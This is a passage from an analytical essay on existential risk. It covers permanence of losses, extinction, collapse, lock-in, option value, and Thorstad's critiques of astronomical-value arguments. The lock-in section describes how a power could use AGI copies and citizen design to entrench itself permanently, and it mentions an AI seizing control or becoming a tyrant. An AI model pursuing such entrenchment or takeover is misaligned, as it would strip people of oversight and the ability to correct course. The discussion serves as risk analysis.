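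A brief but enormous spike of suffering could reduce the expected value of the future by as much as extinction would, so it would count as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's test unless the test also required the loss to be permanent. She suggests that we might add this requirement to exclude such spikes, for the practical reason that none of the catastrophes people actually worry about takes this form. Those catastrophes reduce welfare across the whole future.

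Greaves proposes judging whether a loss is permanent by asking, at each later date, how much of the value still to come is missing. In 2200 the years ahead are worth roughly what they would have been worth had the sadist not acted, so the loss has ended, although it will always be true that the sadist destroyed a great deal of value. After extinction, all future value is missing at every date.

Requiring a loss to be permanent makes the sadist's century an okay outcome under Maxipok. Anyone who follows the rule therefore gives no weight to preventing it, even though preventing it might be worth as much as preventing extinction. Permanence matters mainly because it tends to make losses very large, but in this unusual case the loss is very large without being permanent.

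Calling a loss "permanent" means judging that it is very unlikely to be reversed, not that reversal is strictly impossible. The stricter definition would exclude a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. People can badly misjudge the chance of reversal.

### A lock-in that nobody knows about

Greaves explores this possibility in "Secret lock-in". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and a resistance movement forms. Suppose the resistance has a 60 per cent chance of winning, given the evidence. If victory would restore a future worth 100 and a lasting dictatorship is worth 0, the expected value of the future is 60. In fact, powerful AI has already made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows. When the secret gets out, the expected value drops from 60 to almost nothing, which looks like a second catastrophe.

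Greaves thinks it is better to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and that the leak only revealed it. This result depends on how we calculate the probabilities. Conditioning on the leak means asking how likely other things are, given that it happens. A leak is strong evidence of a lock-in, so conditioning on it makes the future look bleak. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, in which we ask what would happen if an event occurred, and hold fixed whatever the event does not cause. The leak doesn't cause the lock-in, so the chance of victory stays at 60 per cent. In the cases where the resistance could have won, the leaked evidence would be misleading.

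Another solution is to use objective chances instead of evidence. President Kennedy seems to have had something like this in mind when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". On this approach, the chance of recovery fell to nearly zero when the regime took over, whatever people believed. Greaves is inclined to reject it because we would have to decide which level of description to take the chances from, and there are many between chemistry and social science.

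We can't directly observe that a loss is permanent. A regime's age doesn't settle the question, because one that has lasted 500 years may still fall and a new one may already be impossible to remove. We have to work out what recovery would require and how likely it is, and the answers are very different for extinction, collapse and lock-in.

### Extinction

Extinction is the clearest case of an irreversible loss, because no one would be left to reverse it. The loss could become irreversible before the last person dies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes extinction from the loss of the ability to reproduce while people are still alive, and notes that concluding the second leads to the first takes further assumptions about biology and technology. A sterile population with working artificial reproduction, for example, might still recover.

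The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) that if humans went extinct, other civilisations might well replace ours in this part of the universe. If most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If no other species did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle the region at around 50 per cent. If both chances are 50 per cent, the region has a 25 per cent chance of staying empty. Preventing extinction would then be worth about 75 per cent less than if the region were certain to stay empty, provided the replacements would be as good as we are.

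Bostrom is more doubtful. He thinks it very far from certain that intelligence would evolve again, especially if the catastrophe also killed the great apes, and he sees no guarantee that a new species would have the qualities we value. We have little evidence either way, because we know of only one technological civilisation that the Earth has produced. Even if MacAskill is right, a quarter of an astronomical value is still astronomical. His argument matters more when we compare extinction with lock-in, because a permanent regime that spread through space could also keep out any civilisation that might otherwise replace ours.

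### Collapse without recovery

A collapse leaves survivors, so it is permanent only if something stops them from rebuilding. Bostrom suggests that a critical resource might be lost, the human gene pool might degenerate irreversibly, or someone might discover a way for tiny groups to bring down civilisation, a discovery nobody could erase. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is not evidence that recovery would fail, and that humanity could recover without restoring today's institutions or technology.

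History is limited evidence of whether a global industrial civilisation could recover from collapse, because none has ever collapsed. University College Cork's *What is societal collapse?* defines collapse as a difficult-to-reverse loss of the capacity to carry out basic functions, and argues that a hierarchy can fall without such a collapse. If a king loses his throne and the farmers carry on as before, their survival is weak evidence that people could rebuild after losing the ability to feed themselves. Past collapses were also regional, so people elsewhere kept their crops, tools and skills.

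In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years. Each year, technology grows by a fixed amount and the stock of resources shrinks. When resources run out or a random disaster strikes, civilisation collapses and keeps only a fraction of its technology. It then lies dormant for a set period before restarting with some of its resources restored. Across the ten futures, civilisation was active for between 38 and 100 per cent of the time. The rate of resource use and the share of resources restored after a collapse consistently made the most difference.

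Recovery is built into the model, so these results are not evidence that people would rebuild, though they may be useful for comparing assumptions. In the future called "Living with the Land", resources last 240 years. Civilisation then lies dormant for 100 years and restarts with a tenth of its original resources, which last 24 years before the cycle repeats. Each collapse destroys 80 per cent of its technology. With the model's central values, technology is below 4 per cent of its starting level after the fifth collapse, yet civilisation still returns 100 years later, as before. Blanco and colleagues state that they did not base their values for the depth of collapse and the speed of recovery on observation.

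A slow recovery would not by itself make a collapse permanent. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so suppose the risk of natural extinction is one in 500,000 per year. Survivors who needed 5,000 years to rebuild would have about a 1 per cent chance of dying out first. If they needed 50,000 years, the chance would be nearly 10 per cent. These figures could be too low if the catastrophe left behind a poisoned environment or an engineered disease. But they suggest that a collapse would be permanent only if something kept preventing recovery.

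### Lock-in by machines or by distance

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses "lock-in" to mean entering a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. This can happen even when change is physically possible, because the people in charge may be able to change course but never want to.

Forethought argues that lock-in could follow a long history of change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Rulers have lost control because they died, because their successors had other values, or because rivals, rebels and new technologies overtook them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, might remove each of these causes.

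A dominant world power could begin by writing a constitution and training an AGI to understand and enforce it. The AGI would control the police and the army, or the machines that did their work, and would watch for attempts to build disloyal ones. The government would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single attack could destroy it. It could also occasionally reload the original version to check that later versions had kept the same goals. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution means.

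A loss could also become irreversible through the division of space, which does not require a single world government. Star systems are so far apart that a defender might hold one against a much stronger attacker. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that defenders could surround themselves with protective dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, the first division of space might last indefinitely. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, so the division could happen soon after the necessary technology arrived.

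A ruler could turn temporary control into permanent control. Someone secure for ten years could use that time to become secure for 20 more, and then for another 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the risk of losing power is 10 per cent in the first of these terms and halves with each new term, the chance of never losing it is about 81 per cent. Even if the risk stayed at 10 per cent per term, there would be a 12 per cent chance of keeping power for 20 terms, which together would last about ten million years.

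One reason to doubt that a lock-in would last so long is that the AGI's beliefs may drift. An AGI that governs for a million years has to keep learning, and what it learns may change how it applies its constitution or what it takes words such as "person" to mean. Consulting its original version would help only up to a point. The original would need new developments explained to it before it could rule on them, as James Madison would with data centres, and the explanation might influence its ruling.

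Accidental failure is another problem for the lock-in argument. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, a regime must keep its average annual risk of failure to about one in ten billion. No human institution has come close to showing such reliability. Defenders can answer that many backup copies would make accidental failure very unlikely, though copies that share a flaw may all fail together.

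Forethought expects that a regime with advanced technology could prevent rebellion by designing its citizens to support it, without even needing to watch them. This would not work on people born before the regime learned how to do it, and some of them might help run the regime. A dictator might also have a change of heart.

Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues that any power that dominated the Earth would still face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is not really at issue. He seems right about the word, but a billion years would cover most or all of the Earth's habitable future.

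These objections leave lock-in possible, but they show that the case for it depends on machines far more reliable than any known institution. *Beyond Existential Risk* judges lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. The evidence for this is mostly an argument about what future technology would allow. In Forethought's longest example of deliberate entrenchment, the American founders' liberal values have survived, in modified form, for about 250 years.

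### The economics of irreversible choice

Even if we can't tell whether a choice would be permanent, the possibility gives us a reason to find out more before making it. Two economics papers explained why in 1974. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considered whether to develop a natural area when people do not yet know how much they will come to value it. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. A planner who looks only at average costs and benefits will be too willing to flood a valley, because only preserving it leaves the choice open to a later government.

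The result holds even for a planner who has no dislike of risk and cares only about expected value, as long as the calculation includes the chance to learn before choosing. Arrow and Fisher called the extra benefit of preserving that chance quasi-option value. It is a kind of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Suppose a government can deploy a new technology now and gain 10 immediately. Later the technology will bring either a further gain of 50 or a loss of 60, with equal odds. If the government waits, it gives up the first 10 but learns which outcome to expect before deciding whether to deploy it.

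| Choice | If the technology is good | If it is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy now, irreversibly | 60 | −50 | 5 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Deploy now, with the power to withdraw | 60 | 10 | 35 |

Waiting, at 25, is much better than either of the options in the first two rows, because it avoids the loss of 60. A government that compared only those two would deploy, since 5 is better than 0. If the government could withdraw the technology as soon as it learned the bad news, it should deploy at once and expect 35. Uncertainty therefore justifies the delay only because deployment is irreversible.

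The case for waiting also depends on the government still being able to choose later. A rival might deploy the technology first, or some other disaster might make the decision irrelevant. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that the government will still have the choice, and losing it is worth 0, waiting is worth 2.5, which is less than deploying now. In this example, waiting is better only if the chance is above 20 per cent. Waiting is worth even less if losing the choice means that a reckless rival deploys the technology.

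The information must also be good enough. Suppose the choice is certain to stay open, but the government learns the answer from a test that is right 80 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth 14. If the test is right only 60 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 3, and the government should deploy. If the only way to learn whether the technology is dangerous is to deploy it, the government learns nothing by waiting, so waiting has an expected value of 0. This seriously limits the argument when the danger is existential, because the deployment that reveals the danger might leave no survivors.

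### Keeping options alive

Bostrom extends the argument from facts to values. He writes that we may be deeply confused about what a good future would be, and perhaps unable to imagine the best possibilities. He therefore thinks we should preserve and improve our ability to recognise what is valuable and act on it, rather than choose a final goal now. Preventing existential catastrophe keeps open the future he wants, in which people have better judgement, are better able to cooperate, and have more technology and resources than we do, without their values having been corrupted along the way.

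If it turned out, after long reflection, that humanity ought to end, survivors could still end it, but nobody could bring humanity back after a premature extinction. Bostrom writes that humanity would ideally acquire the means of "collective euthanasia" for the unlikely event that it chose to use them, but only after it had become wise enough not to use them by mistake.

Keeping options open can require moving forward. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stay on its launch pad or travel through space for a long time, but in between it burns fuel that will soon run out. Throttling back to a hover would keep it in one place for longer, but it would crash when the fuel was gone. The crew would do better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. Bostrom concludes that we should look for a sustainable trajectory, even if it passes through less sustainable states.

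The rocket analogy shows that delay can remove options, as in the example of the rival. But engineers know how to get a rocket into orbit, and Bostrom admits that nobody knows how to solve the corresponding problem for humanity. Someone who agrees that humanity, like a rocket in mid-air, can't stay where it is can still disagree about whether more technology would help or make the problem harder.

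Protecting options can also require a power strong enough to remove them. Bostrom warns that global coordination strong enough to monitor everyone indefinitely would create its own risk of permanent repression. Hanson reports that MacAskill worries that one culture could entrench itself by outcompeting the others, and wants a central power able to stop change for a while and limit that competition. If lock-in escape velocity is a real danger, giving a central power even temporary control of this kind is risky, because the control could become permanent.

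Survivors may also lack the will to use the options they inherit. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that future people might discover what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments because they do not want their preferences to change. If our descendants had an 80 per cent chance of discovering the best use of their resources, but only a 25 per cent chance of acting on that discovery, they would have a 20 per cent chance of putting those resources to their best use. Bostrom partly anticipates this problem when he asks that nothing corrupt people's values along the way, but survival alone does not ensure that. Forethought notes that moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views in open debate, and a ruler who controlled the whole world would never have to listen to an opponent.

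## How much a small reduction in risk is worth

The future could be so large that even a slightly better chance of reaching it seems to outweigh almost anything we could do for people alive today, even though survivors might waste the options they inherit. Bostrom argues for this by multiplying the number of lives the future could hold by the reduction in the risk of losing them. The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument, but thinks the value of reducing the risk is usually far smaller than Bostrom calculates. A civilisation that survives this century could still perish in the next, and it may never contain nearly as many people as the universe has room for.

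### Three estimates of the size of the future

Bostrom gives three estimates, each of which he regards as conservative on its own assumptions.

| Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ human lives | People stay on Earth, which supports a billion of them for a billion years |
| 10³⁴ years of biological human life | People settle every suitable planet they can reach |
| 10⁵⁴ years of life for emulated minds | Civilisation uses the energy of stars to run minds on computers |

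Bostrom's lowest figure is 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. That is more than a million times the number of people alive today, even though he assumes a population only an eighth as large as ours.

For the middle figure, he estimates how much of the universe a civilisation could ever reach, given that accelerating cosmic expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of range. He assumes that one star in 1,000 has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. His total implies roughly 10¹⁶ such planets. He admits that these assumptions are debatable, but the number would still be enormous if it were off by a few factors of ten.

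An emulated mind is a working copy of a human brain in software. Bostrom's highest figure uses the futurist Robert Bradbury's estimate that very advanced computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. If emulating a brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, each star could power 10²⁵ minds at once over an average lifetime of five billion years. The figure also depends on such minds having experiences worth having, which can't be inferred from the calculation.

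### From a large future to a priority

A millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸, or one chance in a hundred million. Bostrom states that cutting existential risk by this much is worth at least 100 million lives on his lowest estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, which is correct since 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸. A project that achieved such a cut would almost certainly make no difference, but its expected value would exceed that of saving everyone in a country the size of Vietnam.

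He then assumes that the highest estimate, equal to 10⁵² ordinary lives, has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and considers cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He values this cut at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His own figures give 10³⁰, so he understates his case by a factor of ten billion. The error does not affect his conclusion that the tiniest reduction in existential risk may be worth more than certainly saving a billion people. He adds that if someone did save a billion people, the effect on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves.

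The calculation depends on which centuries "existential risk" covers. A reduction in risk adds a 10⁻⁸ chance of all 10¹⁶ lives only if it raises humanity's chance of surviving all of the next ten million centuries by 10⁻⁸. Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics* that people today can mainly affect the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few.

If the risk per century is always *r*, the chance of surviving ten million centuries is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even one in a hundred million, *r* would have to be about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20 per cent this century, around a hundred thousand times higher. A seemingly minute increase in the chance of surviving that long would therefore require making every future century extremely safe. This objection is strong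 if risk stays roughly constant, but much weaker if nearly all of it falls in the next few centuries.

### What later risk does to the calculation

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, develops the objection with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century humanity survives is worth *v*, each carries the same risk *r*, and every catastrophe is an extinction. If we get through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is:

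*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v*/*r*

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risk alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by *f* × *r*. Multiplying this by the value of getting through gives the value of the project:

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The value of halving this century's risk is the same whether the risk is high or low. At 20 per cent risk per century, getting through this century is worth 5*v*, so halving this century's risk adds 10 percentage points × 5*v* = 0.5*v*. At 2 per cent, getting through is worth 50*v*, so halving the risk adds 1 percentage point × 50*v*, which is also 0.5*v*. A higher risk gives us more to prevent but makes the future we save proportionately shorter. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only *v*, the value of a single century.

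In Bostrom's example, a billion people live for a hundred years each, so *v* is a billion lives. If the risk in every later century is 20 per cent, taking a millionth of a percentage point off this century's risk is worth 10⁻⁸ × 5 × 10⁹, or 50 lives, compared with Bostrom's figure of 100 million.

Larger cuts are still very valuable in this model. Reducing the risk from 20 per cent to 19.8 per cent would be worth ten million lives, and a government that could do it cheaply should. In *#18 David Thorstad* (2025), an interview with Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad separates whether such work does good from whether it does the most good. He praises efforts to prevent pandemics, but thinks preventing malaria might be better once we stop counting astronomical numbers of future people.

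In Thorstad's model, a higher risk doesn't strengthen the case for making its reduction a priority, though people usually argue that a danger deserves attention because it is likely. A higher risk weakens the case if we compare cuts of equal size in percentage points. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by one point is worth 0.05*v*, while cutting a 2 per cent risk by one point is worth ten times as much.

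He checks whether more generous assumptions would support the astronomical figures. Later centuries might be more valuable than ours because they contain more people with better lives. If a century's value grows in proportion to time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v* at 20 per cent risk. If it grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5*v*, and if it grows with the cube, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in every direction, 60.5*v*. These are large sums, but growth raises the figure far more for optimists about risk. At 0.2 per cent risk, the same cut is worth about 75 million *v* under cubic growth.

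We might also reduce risk in every century, perhaps by founding an institution that never decays. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, cutting every century's risk by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of *v*, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45*v*. The value grows without limit only as the cut approaches 100 per cent, and Thorstad knows of no proposal that could achieve a cut that large.

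### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a dangerous period between acquiring the power to destroy themselves and learning to control it. The time of perils hypothesis holds that humanity is in such a period, and that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries.

The model gives very different results if risk falls sharply after this century. Suppose this century's risk is 20 per cent and later risk is 0.01 per cent a century. Getting through this century is then worth *v*/0.0001, or 10,000*v*. Removing the 20 per cent risk is worth a fifth of that, 2,000*v*, compared with *v* if risk stays at 20 per cent. Reducing this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100,000 lives in Bostrom's example. To get back to his 100 million, later risk would have to be well below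 one in ten million per century.

The danger also has to end soon. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show the value of removing this century's risk, assuming a 20 per cent risk in each century until the dangerous period ends.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20*v* | 200*v* | 2,000*v* |
| 5 centuries | 9*v* | 83*v* | 820*v* |
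| 10 centuries | 4*v* | 28*v* | 269*v* |
| 20 centuries | 1.3*v* | 3.9*v* | 30*v* |
| 50 centuries | 1*v* | 1*v* | 1*v* |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger will end after the weekend, she should do a great deal to stay alive. If it will last all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does this weekend, so she might do better to enjoy it.

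Settling other planets would protect us from most natural disasters, since asteroids, for example, are very unlikely to ruin two planets in quick succession. Thorstad agrees, but pessimists mainly fear dangers that people create. Ord, for example, puts the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and the risk from natural causes at one in 10,000. A colony on Mars might not stop a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth, and travellers could bring an engineered disease with them.

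Settlements around other stars would be safer because a disaster could take years to reach them. Thorstad expects this protection to be many millennia away, and if the risk is 20 per cent a century, humanity has only about a 1 per cent chance of surviving two millennia. His objection depends heavily on that timing. A craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cover the typical distance between neighbouring stars in about 50 years, though it would take longer to build a society there that could survive without help.

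Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individual people do not change much. Thorstad infers that unity could make reducing existential risk at most about 20 times as important to the leaders of the largest countries, because a world government would answer to 20 times as many people as a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, and to only about six times as many as India or China. This is much smaller than the factor of 2,000 by which risk would fall if it went from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

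The comparison is suggestive, but a government with 20 times as much reason to act might cut risk by much more or much less than a factor of 20. For example, a treaty that every country obeyed could remove a danger that no country could reduce alone. Thorstad's doubt about patience is harder to answer, because although some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, voters may remove a government that asks them for large sacrifices on behalf of people who will live a million years from now.

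The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that economic growth could end the time of perils. In his model, risk is proportional to *C*^ε/*H*^β, where *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of safety measures, and ε and β set how strongly each affects risk. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so a society that allocates its resources well spends a growing share on safety. Under a range of conditions, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero.

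Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but points out that the dangers pessimists fear come mostly from new technology, which in this model also produces the safety measures. A technology for deflecting asteroids, for instance, could also be used to aim one at the Earth. Aschenbrenner's result also requires resources to go where they do the most good, and many people who work on existential risk say the world spends far too little on reducing it.

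An AI that shared our aims could detect new diseases, block hostile AIs and enforce arms treaties indefinitely. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a note because it raises too many questions for one paper. He concludes that the hypothesis is poorly supported without assessing a reason that many of its supporters find especially persuasive.

One difficulty with this argument is that building such an AI may be one of the greatest dangers of the period it is supposed to end. Another is that an AI able to suppress every threat for a million years would have much the same powers as the permanent regime that Forethought describes. A risk of 0.01 per cent per century is about one in a million per year, and to count as existential safety, that figure would have to include the risk of the AI becoming a tyrant.

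### Is a 1 per cent chance enough?

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies that the hypothesis does not have to be likely. Suppose we give it a 1 per cent chance, and give a 99 per cent chance to risk staying at 20 per cent. The expected value of removing this century's risk is then 0.99 × *v* + 0.01 × 2,000*v*, or about 21*v*. Nearly all of that value comes from the hypothesis we think is probably false. To show that the stakes are low, a critic would have to show that every high-stakes hypothesis is extremely improbable.

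In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a blog post answering this reply, Thorstad asks why the probability should be as high as 1 per cent. The version of the hypothesis that yields enormous values combines several claims: that risk is very high now, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will stay low for perhaps a billion years. He compares this with a "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would give that a chance of less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and merely describing how bad it would be could not change his mind.

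Yetter-Chappell answered that the carols are not remotely as credible, and that his 1 per cent was meant to illustrate how expected value works. He seems right about the carols. People want to avoid disasters and will go on trying to, so they might deliberately bring about a fall in risk, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols. This makes a fall more likely than an arbitrary story, but it doesn't establish whether the probability of a 2,000-fold fall that lasts for a million years is 10 per cent or one in 100,000. In the example above, the hypothesis adds more than *v* only if its probability is above about one in 2,000.

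### Background risk

Preventing one kind of catastrophe leaves the others in place. Thorstad calls these other dangers background risk and argues that estimates of the value of preventing a single danger often leave them out.

Thorstad's main example is a 2017 study of biosecurity by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1 per cent of its current level. They assumed that humanity would otherwise have ten billion people for a million years, so 10¹⁶ years of life were at stake. In one of their three models, which puts the biological risk at between 0.005 and 0.014 per cent per century, the programme would cost $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. Thorstad takes $100 as a rough benchmark for the best global health charities, so this looks like an excellent investment.

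When he adds a total risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. The cost rises again, to between about $35,000 and $100,000, if the programme reduces biological risk only in this century. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so the programme might still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but it would be hundreds of times less cost-effective than the health charities.

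That comparison mixes an optimistic view of biological risk with a pessimistic view of everything else. Someone who puts total risk at 20 per cent probably thinks engineered diseases account for much more than a thousandth of it. In another of the three models, biological risk is 0.5 to 2 per cent per century, which fits a pessimist's view better. With that range, Thorstad's corrections give a cost of $250 to $1,000 per year of life. This is still worse than his benchmark, but close enough that a cheaper or more effective programme could beat it.

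### How many people there will be

Bostrom estimates how many people the universe could support, but demographers' forecasts, which are based on how many children people will actually have, are much lower. The worldwide average has fallen from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and population shrinks in the long run if the average stays below roughly two. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, whose work Thorstad cites, calculate that if it settles at 1.66, no more than 20 to 30 billion people will be born from now on, even without a catastrophe. MacAskill's picture of ten billion people living on Earth for 500 million years implies 5 × 10¹⁶ people.

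Thorstad doubts that population will recover through groups with large families becoming a growing share of humanity, or through technology making it easier to raise children. Birth rates are falling quickly even in the groups where they are highest, and children often don't copy the size of their parents' families. Washing machines and disposable nappies have already made parenthood easier without reversing the decline.

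These are good reasons not to expect a full planet, let alone a full galaxy. But they are much weaker evidence about the next million years, because demographers have observed falling birth rates for only a couple of centuries. If MacAskill's figure has a 1 per cent chance of being right, it adds 5 × 10¹⁴ expected lives, about 20,000 times the demographers' 25 billion. The number of emulated minds also would not depend on human birth rates. Thorstad accepts that people could program digital populations to value expansion, but notes that anyone relying on this possibility may have to care more about the safety of those populations than about ours.

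Population also affects how quickly humanity could spread through space. Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, compared spending a million dollars on global health with spending it on preventing extinction over the next thousand years. In his model, humanity then expands in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and preventing extinction has the higher expected value if later risk is below about 1.3 per cent per century. Thorstad assumes instead that settlers spend a thousand years filling each new planet before moving on, which slows expansion to a two-hundredth of the speed of light. Preventing extinction then has the higher expected value only if later risk is below about 0.15 per cent per century.

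Thorstad concludes that if longtermists have overlooked three important factors, they have probably overlooked others, and nobody should be very confident in these estimates. A participant in the 2025 forum thread *is there actually a standard or convincing response to david* replied that some of the missing factors may raise the value of the future, and that Thorstad has probably not looked as hard for those. Another noted that Thorstad accepts that most of the good from funding the Spaceguard Survey, a search for dangerous asteroids, probably lies in the far future. Astronomers can predict the paths of asteroids very precisely, so the survey's benefits are much easier to assess than those of most efforts to reduce existential risk.

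### Tiny probabilities

Bostrom's larger estimates create a problem for maximising expected value even if they are correct. Suppose a government can either save a billion people for certain or take a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of securing 10⁵² future lives. The gamble is about as likely to succeed as a coin is to land heads 133 times in a row, but its expected value is a trillion lives. A government that maximised expected value would therefore let the billion die and take the gamble, which would almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that such a trade is worth making whenever the prize is large enough.

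Applied strictly, Maxipok is even more extreme, because how good the outcome would be makes no difference. Any increase in the chance of an okay outcome, however small, outranks any benefit that leaves this chance unchanged. Bostrom offers Maxipok only as a rule of thumb and acknowledges in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value.

One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad reports that the Marquis de Condorcet suggested about 10⁻⁵, the mathematician Émile Borel 10⁻⁶, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The wide range shows how arbitrary the choice is. A threshold can also make a group ignore something important. If a million donors together have a 10⁻⁵ chance of preventing a catastrophe, each may have only a 10⁻¹¹ chance of making the difference, so none of them would give if they all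 used Borel's threshold.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), prove that every alternative to fanaticism has a serious drawback. Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain, and someone offers you a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000 instead. This seems a good trade, so you accept. They then offer more trades, each of which multiplies the number of people by ten and cuts your chance of success by 1 per cent of its current value. After 2,000 trades, you have about one chance in 540 million of saving an unimaginable number of people.

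Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. If you accept every trade and stand by the result, you are reckless. You have given up a certain benefit for a tiny chance of a vast one, and further trades could make that chance as small as anyone likes. If you stop somewhere, you are timid, because at that point you refuse a very slightly lower chance of success no matter how much larger the prize becomes. A theory that limits how valuable any outcome can be is timid in this way. If you judge each trade an improvement but deny that the last position is better than the first, you must reject transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

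People who work on existential risk can partly avoid this problem if the probabilities involved are not tiny. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. They compare this with the one in a million risk of dying while cycling 35 miles, which is enough to make wearing a helmet seem sensible. If this century's risk is 5 per cent and governments could remove a tenth of it, their chance of preventing a catastrophe would be one in 200, far above any of the proposed thresholds.

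Thorstad replies that the probability falls quickly when the argument also depends on other uncertain claims. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that later risk will become very low and, if it does, a 1 per cent chance that the population will become enormous. The governments still have a one in 200 chance of preventing a catastrophe this century, but their chance of securing that enormous future is one in two million, which Borel would ignore and Monton would not.

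## What different moral views say about the priority

Bostrom and Thorstad disagree about how many people will live after us, but both count every future life that a catastrophe would prevent as a loss. Thorstad does so only for the sake of argument, and many philosophers reject the assumption. Most of them still think an existential catastrophe would be bad, but far fewer of their theories make avoiding one the top priority. Some of these theories even imply that extinction would be better than certain futures that Maxipok counts as okay.

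### The total view and the quality of the future

On the total view, extinction would be an immense loss if the lives it prevented would have been good on balance. Parfit leaned towards thinking they would be, and wrote in the last book he published that our descendants might make the future very good. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, replies that this is a much weaker claim than saying they will.

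The sum also has to include animals. American farms produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007, more than the number of people now on Earth. Many writers believe these birds would be better off never having lived, though others think their lives are dull but tolerable. If the first group is right and people keep farming this way indefinitely, the total view might favour extinction. Wild animals make the sum even harder to work out. Human activity has greatly reduced their numbers, which is a loss if their lives are good and a gain if they mostly suffer.

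A supporter of Maxipok can answer that a civilisation lasting a billion years need not treat animals as we do. But this reply relies on a forecast of how our descendants will behave, and survival comes first on the total view only if that forecast is right.

### If nobody comes after us

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines that we discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. This would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition if humanity still had most of its potential ahead of it. But nobody dies early, and on a person-affecting view extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills, so it is hard to identify anyone whom this extinction harms.

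The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that someone we never create bears no burden, and so has no grounds for rejecting a principle that allows us not to create them. She still thinks causing extinction would be wrong, for example because it would cut short existing people's lives.

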